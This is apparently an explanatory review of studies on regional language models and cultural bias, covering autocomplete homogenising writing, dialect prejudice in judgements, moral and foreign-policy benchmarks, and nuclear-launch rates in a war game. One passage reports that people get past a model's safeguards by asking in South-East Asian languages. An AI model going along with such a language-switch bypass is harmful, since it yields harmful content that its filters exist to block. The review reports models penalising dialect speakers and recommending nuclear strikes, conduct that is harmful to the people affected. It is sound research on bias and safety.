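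In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, Tan (2025), a senior minister of state in Singapore, put the government's budget for a programme that includes SEA-LION and a second national model at S$70 million. Tan acknowledged that SEA-LION is not a frontier model and stressed regional context, training local engineers and helping businesses build products. More than 200 teams registered for a regional competition to build applications with such models.

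Safety is another argument for regional models. Mark Pereira of AI Singapore told Thian that people can get around a model's safeguards by asking for something harmful in a South-East Asian language. AI Singapore has released a separate filter, SEA-Guard, that it trained on the region's standards of harm.

Governments also worry about losing access to foreign models. 华尔街见闻 cites Anthropic's Fable 5, which was suspended under a US export-control directive days after its release in June 2026 and became available worldwide again only in July. A country that runs a downloaded model on its own computers doesn't face this risk. An unmodified copy of Qwen or Gemma would protect it as well as a regionally trained model would, so this is an argument for local computing more than for regional training.

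The main argument against the spending is that general models keep improving, so a regional model may be out of date soon after its release. After a trillion tokens of extra training, humain-m3 led the best general models by only two points. The Indian evidence also doesn't support the hope that a local developer will automatically produce a model with local values. A national model could also give a government more influence over what its citizens read; Humain's chairman, for example, is the Saudi crown prince.

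Regional text and tests may be a better investment than any particular model, because they remain useful when a better starting model appears. Agarwal and colleagues want universities and local organisations to maintain collections of original writing and decide who may use them. SEA-LION has used five families of starting models, and AI Singapore can apply its regional examples and its SEA-HELM tests to the next one.

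## Effects on people's writing and on decisions about people

Whether a country needs its own models depends partly on how foreign ones affect the people who use them. To study this, some researchers watch people write with a model's help. Others give a model a decision to make and change one detail, such as the dialect of the person it affects or the language of the question.

### Indian and American writers

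Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They kept only people who had lived in one country all their lives. Everyone wrote four short texts in English, each at least 50 words. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers chose 65 participants at random to receive autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. When these writers paused, a phrase of up to ten words appeared in grey, and they could press tab to insert it.

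Both groups wrote faster with suggestions. The Indians' average time per text fell from 278 seconds to 180 (35%), and the Americans' fell from 232 to 161 (30%). The two reductions were statistically indistinguishable. Saving more than a minute and a half on such a short text is a benefit for people writing in what is usually a second language.

Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the Americans gained more. The Indians relied more on the model, which supplied 53% of the characters in their texts, compared with 42% in the Americans'. The researchers also divided each writer's speed by the number of suggestions accepted, and the Indians scored lower. But this measure lowers the score of anyone who accepts more suggestions. If two people both write 0.4 words per second, and one accepts three suggestions while the other accepts six, the second person's score is half the first's.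 The calculation also leaves out how fast either of them would have written alone. The writing times are better evidence, and they show about equal gains.

The evidence for a change in style is stronger. The researchers used an embedding model to compare the meanings of Indian and American texts on the same topic. Average similarity rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. The suggestions moved Indian texts towards the Americans' unaided writing more than they moved American texts towards the Indians', although both effects were small.

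A classifier trained to guess each writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have scored 55%. Emails asking for leave rarely mention food or festivals, so the suggestions must have changed the phrasing as well as the subject matter. The suggestions did not significantly reduce the Indian writers' errors, so better grammar doesn't explain the change.

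The suggestions seem to have affected how people described a festival more than which one they chose. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, also mentioned lamps but called the festival a time for "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which would fit almost any holiday. The model's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, but only five of the 36 Indians with suggestions wrote about it, nearly the same share as the three of 24 without them.

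Because the researchers assigned the suggestions at random, they can attribute these differences to the suggestions. They did not ask readers to judge the texts, so the experiment can't show whether an Indian manager would find the emails less suitable. It also can't show whether people keep the new style when they write alone. The researchers tested only one developer's model, but switching to another developer's might not help much. In the later study of Indian models, most of Sarvam-M's first suggestions about food and public figures weren't Indian either.

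### Rewriting Nigerian English

An editing tool can change more of a writer's language than autocomplete does, because it replaces words the writer has already chosen. In *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, Agbeleoba tested GPT-4 on Nigerian English, the variety that educated Nigerians and the country's news media use. Nigerian English has its own established vocabulary and grammar, so its features are not mistakes.

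Agbeleoba prepared four news texts, each in a standard and a Nigerian version. When asked to rewrite the Nigerian versions, GPT-4 consistently replaced local features with non-Nigerian ones. It also rated the Nigerian versions as less professional than the standard ones and described their local features as "informalities" or "errors". On other tasks, it was less confident about the tone of the Nigerian versions and failed to recognise some names rooted in Nigerian culture.

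With only four pairs of texts, one badly matched pair could account for much of the difference in scores. GPT-4 is also an old model. But the tasks are close to real work. A Lagos newsroom that used such a model to polish its scripts would broadcast less Nigerian English, and a journalist could get a worse assessment for writing in the normal style of the profession. The study did not test other developers' models, so it can't show whether a newsroom could avoid the problem by switching.

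### Translating workplace emails

Sometimes the user can correct a model's cultural assumptions with a better prompt. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, had GPT-4.5 translate five emails from an American employee to a supervisor into Japanese. The emails made a request, declined an invitation, disagreed with a timeline, apologised for an error and expressed thanks. The researchers used three prompts:

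- The first asked only for a translation.
- The second said that the reader was a Japanese supervisor and asked for a polite, respectful tone.
- The third also explained Japanese business etiquette, including forms of address and indirect refusals.

With the first prompt, GPT-4.5 still used first names, as Americans do, and only added a Japanese honorific. With the second it switched to family names, and with the third it added the supervisor's job title. The detailed prompt also produced humbler phrasing. In the request for more time, for example, the writer said they had failed to check properly.

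Fifty native Japanese speakers then rated all 15 translations without knowing which prompt had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the three prompts' average ratings for appropriateness were 5.52, 5.72 and 5.83. Both longer prompts scored significantly higher than the first, but the difference between those two could be due to chance. Only the most detailed prompt significantly increased the readers' stated willingness to do what the email asked.

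Tenzer and colleagues conclude that users can get a noticeably better translation by adding a line of cultural context. But their second prompt also asked for politeness, which might have helped without any mention of Japan. The improvements were modest because the plain translations were already fairly good, which is a benefit for an employee who knows no Japanese. The study had no human translations for comparison. Its readers rated imagined emails, so it doesn't show that a poor translation would damage a working relationship.

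The remedy is also less available to people who use autocomplete, because the company that builds the email program usually writes the prompt, and the user can't see or change it.

### The same words in two dialects

Researchers use matched-guise testing, which sociolinguists developed for human listeners, to find out whether a model judges people by how they speak. In the original version, participants hear recordings in different dialects or languages and describe the speakers. If the content is the same, any difference in the descriptions must come from the way of speaking.

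For language models, researchers use pairs of written texts. In African American English, "She be working late" means "She usually works late". A researcher could show a model these two sentences, neither of which mentions race, in separate conversations and ask each time what the writer is like.

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested models of the time, including GPT-4, for prejudice against speakers of African American English. The models matched these speakers with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard English. In hypothetical trials, the models were also more likely to convict speakers of African American English and to sentence them to death. The models described African Americans much more positively when the prompt named their race. A developer who tests only for prejudice against named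 groups could therefore miss prejudice against a dialect.

Newer models still have this bias. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. The table shows how the models' ratings of texts in African American English differed from their ratings of standard English.

| Rating | Average difference | Models with a difference in this direction | Statistically significant |
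|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | –0.774 | 19 of 19 | 19 |
| Writer is educated | –0.688 | 19 of 19 | 19 |
| Writer is worth hiring | –0.305 | 19 of 19 | 14 |
| Writer is intelligent | –0.179 | 16 of 19 | 11 |

The study concludes that the bias is common to current models and does not come from any one developer's training. Shared training text would explain why every model marked the dialect down, but the size of the bias varied widely. The difference in professional tone ranged from 0.145 to 0.988, so the least affected model penalised the dialect about a seventh as much as the most affected one. The way some organisations select text or carry out post-training may therefore reduce the bias, though none has removed it.

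The way an employer uses a model also matters. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested pairs of tweets with the same meaning and found more dialect bias when the model saw both tweets together than when it rated each one separately. A hiring tool that ranks applicants against each other may be closer to the side-by-side comparison than to the separate ratings.

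Some differences in treatment are unrelated to dialect, because models also change their answers when someone rewords a question or reorders the options. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) measures this arbitrariness on the same scale as bias against a group. Suppose a model grants refunds to 70% of customers who complain in standard English and 60% of those who make the same complaints in a dialect. The ten-point gap is bias against the dialect. If the model also reverses a fifth of its decisions when customers reword their complaints within the same dialect, all customers face some arbitrariness, and dialect speakers also face the bias.

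Matched-guise tests are good evidence that dialect affects a model's judgement, but weaker evidence of how many people are turned down for a job because of it, since no real applicants or defendants take part. Many of the test texts are tweets, and people usually write job applications in a more standard style. A transcript of a recorded interview would contain more dialect than a CV. Employers also give the model their own instructions and may have staff check the results, which may or may not reduce the bias.

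Dialect speakers can also get worse answers from a model without any such judgement. In Ryan and colleagues' word game, post-training improved Mistral's accuracy more for American speakers than for Indian or Nigerian speakers.

### Trolley problems in 107 languages

Other tests ask a model to make a moral choice and compare its answer with people's. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) uses the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million judgements from people around the world. In each scenario, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and the participant chooses which of two groups the car should spare. The groups differ in one respect: species, sex, age, fitness, social status or number.

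The researchers wrote 460 scenarios in English, translated them into 106 other languages with Google Translate and put them to 19 models. For each of the six differences, they recorded how often a model spared one side, such as humans over pets. They then calculated the model's distance from people's choices:

distance = √((m₁ – h₁)² + (m₂ – h₂)² + … + (m₆ – h₆)²)

Here m is the model's share for each difference and h is the human share, both from 0 to 1. The distance can be at most √6, or about 2.45. A gap of about 25 percentage points on each of the six differences would give a distance of 0.6. Only three models, all from Meta's Llama 3 family, scored below that. GPT-4o Mini was farthest from people.

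This measure can make a model look worse than it is. GPT-4o Mini scored badly mainly because it nearly always chose the same side. For example, it spared humans over pets every time. Suppose people spare the humans in 80% of cases. A model that always spares them and a model that spares them in only 60% of cases are both 0.2 away from people on this difference, though most people would probably prefer a car that ran on the first model.

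All the models' choices varied with the language of the prompt, but Google's three Gemma 2 models were more sensitive to it than OpenAI's three GPT models. Llama 3.1 70B, whose choices were the closest to people's overall, was at a distance of 0.38 from them in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. In Georgian and Filipino, it sometimes spared the animals, which it hardly ever did in other languages. The researchers did not calculate how much of the total variation came from the model and how much from the language, so the study can't show which mattered more.

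Jin and colleagues also report that the models did no worse in low-resource languages, but they measured a language's resources by its number of speakers. Icelandic has far fewer speakers than Tagalog and far more web pages. Their result shows that the number of speakers doesn't predict the distance, though the amount of text still might.

The amount of training text in each language may well have mattered in a different set of moral tests. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) gave models moral questions in six languages and compared their answers with people's. The models generally did best in English, even when the reference answers came from Chinese people. A model that judges badly in Hindi may therefore have misunderstood the question rather than applied different values.

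These studies have little bearing on actual cars, because carmakers don't use chatbots to decide whom a car should hit. Many newer models also avoid such questions, so Jin and colleagues had to start the answer for them with words to the effect that the car should save one group. A person who asks for advice about a sick parent would get a longer answer that gives reasons to weigh.

### Advice to governments

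Several governments are considering using language models for analysis and planning. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested what seven models would recommend in 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Most of the researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, or at the company Scale AI. In one scenario, a country has declared a border treaty void and must either accept its neighbour's refusal to renegotiate or send troops into the disputed area. The researchers inserted different countries into the scenarios, which produced 66,473 questions.

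The models differed significantly only on escalation. Alibaba's Qwen 2 72B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B recommended force most often, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were among the most restrained. The developer's country doesn't explain this pattern, since Qwen is Chinese and Llama is American. The developer doesn't fully explain it either, because Meta's larger Llama 3.1 model was much more restrained than its smaller one.

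All the models tended to give more forceful advice to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. When the only options were to use force or not, three models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but none did so for China, India or Russia.

The published version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026), adds DeepSeek V3, which was among the more forceful models. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* presents this as a tendency DeepSeek shares with other Chinese models, but also reports that DeepSeek was similar to Google's Gemini and the small Llama. One possible cause is training text that all developers share. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) suggests, without testing the idea, that models may lean towards escalation because scholars of international relations write more about how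 conflicts escalate than about how they calm down.

The same team tested newer models in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026). They asked eight American and Chinese models for advice in 151 scenarios about nuclear weapons, putting each question to each model five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, Baidu's ERNIE recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons least often, 8% of the time, and Zhipu's GLM most often, 23% of the time. Both models are Chinese, and the researchers decline to attribute the differences to where a model was developed.

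Three months earlier, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* had warned about Chinese models in particular, reporting that DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10% of the time. In the August paper, every model did so less than 2% of the time, though threats were much more common.

A single answer is also poor evidence of a model's tendency. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% of them a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. An official who asked only once could get advice that conflicts with the model's next answer to the same question.

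Both benchmarks used only English, so they can't compare the effect of language with that of the developer. They also had no human experts answer the same questions, so nobody knows whether the models are more aggressive than the advisers they might assist. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Any harm would therefore come through a person who followed a model's advice, and neither study included such a person.

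### Comparing developers and languages in the same test

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) varied both the developer and the language. Nine models from six developers advised the fictional country Alpha in a board game. Alpha has nuclear weapons, its opponent Beta has none, and launching them wins the game at once. In one version, Alpha is already certain to win without launching them. Each model played this version 30 times in each of four languages. The table shows how often each model launched the weapons.

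| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 79% | 85% | 68% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 97% | 100% | 97% |
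| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

The choice of model mattered far more than the language. Launch rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus to 99% for Mistral when averaged over the four languages, but only from 53% in Japanese to 65% in Portuguese when averaged over the nine models. The three Claude models had the lowest launch rates, so the developer seems to matter. The developer's country again does not seem to matter, since GPT-5.2 launched about as often as the Chinese models.

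For some models, though, language made a large difference. Claude Sonnet stopped launching in Japanese, while Gemini Pro launched every time in French and Portuguese but only about half the time in English. A safety test in English alone would have overestimated the risk of using Claude Sonnet in Japanese and underestimated the risk of using Gemini Pro in French.

Touchent then varied the language of the prompt and the language of Claude Sonnet's reasoning independently. With an English prompt, the model launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the rates were 80% and 7%. The language of reasoning had the larger effect, and a poor translation of the prompt can't explain it. But just telling the model to write out its analysis in English had raised the rate from 40% to 93%, so the figures depend heavily on the instructions.

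When reasoning in Japanese, Claude Sonnet often mentioned moral consequences and lost lives, although the prompt did not. Touchent suggests that the model draws on the way Japanese writers discuss nuclear weapons after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. This is plausible but untested, because the developers don't publish their training text. The game also limits what the results mean, because the prompt told each model that its leaders expected it to win, and a model that launches in a board game may give quite different advice in a real crisis.

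Language had a more consistent effect on answers about the war in Ukraine. Chupilkin (*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, 2026) asked recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google how far they agreed with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements, in 112 languages. The score is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, so –100 is the most pro-Ukrainian result possible. The models favoured Ukraine in every language, but the combined score was –70 in Ukrainian, –54 in Swedish, –45 in Russian and –27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic.

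The three models ranked countries in a similar order when Chupilkin assigned each country the scores of its official languages (correlations of 0.59 to 0.76). Their answers were also more favourable to Russia in the languages of countries whose people view Russia more favourably. Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the training text, but he did not trace any of it. His suggestion would fit Waight and colleagues' findings on state media.

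Weak language ability could also explain some of the pattern. If a model is poor at Sango, its answers might show no strong agreement or disagreement, which would bring its score closer to zero and make it look more favourable to Russia. This wouldn't explain the difference between Swedish and Russian, because the models handle both languages well.

In a 2026 survey that Chupilkin cites, 10% of people said they had used a chatbot for news in the previous week. His study didn't test human readers, so it can't show whether people who ask chatbots about the war in different languages form different beliefs.
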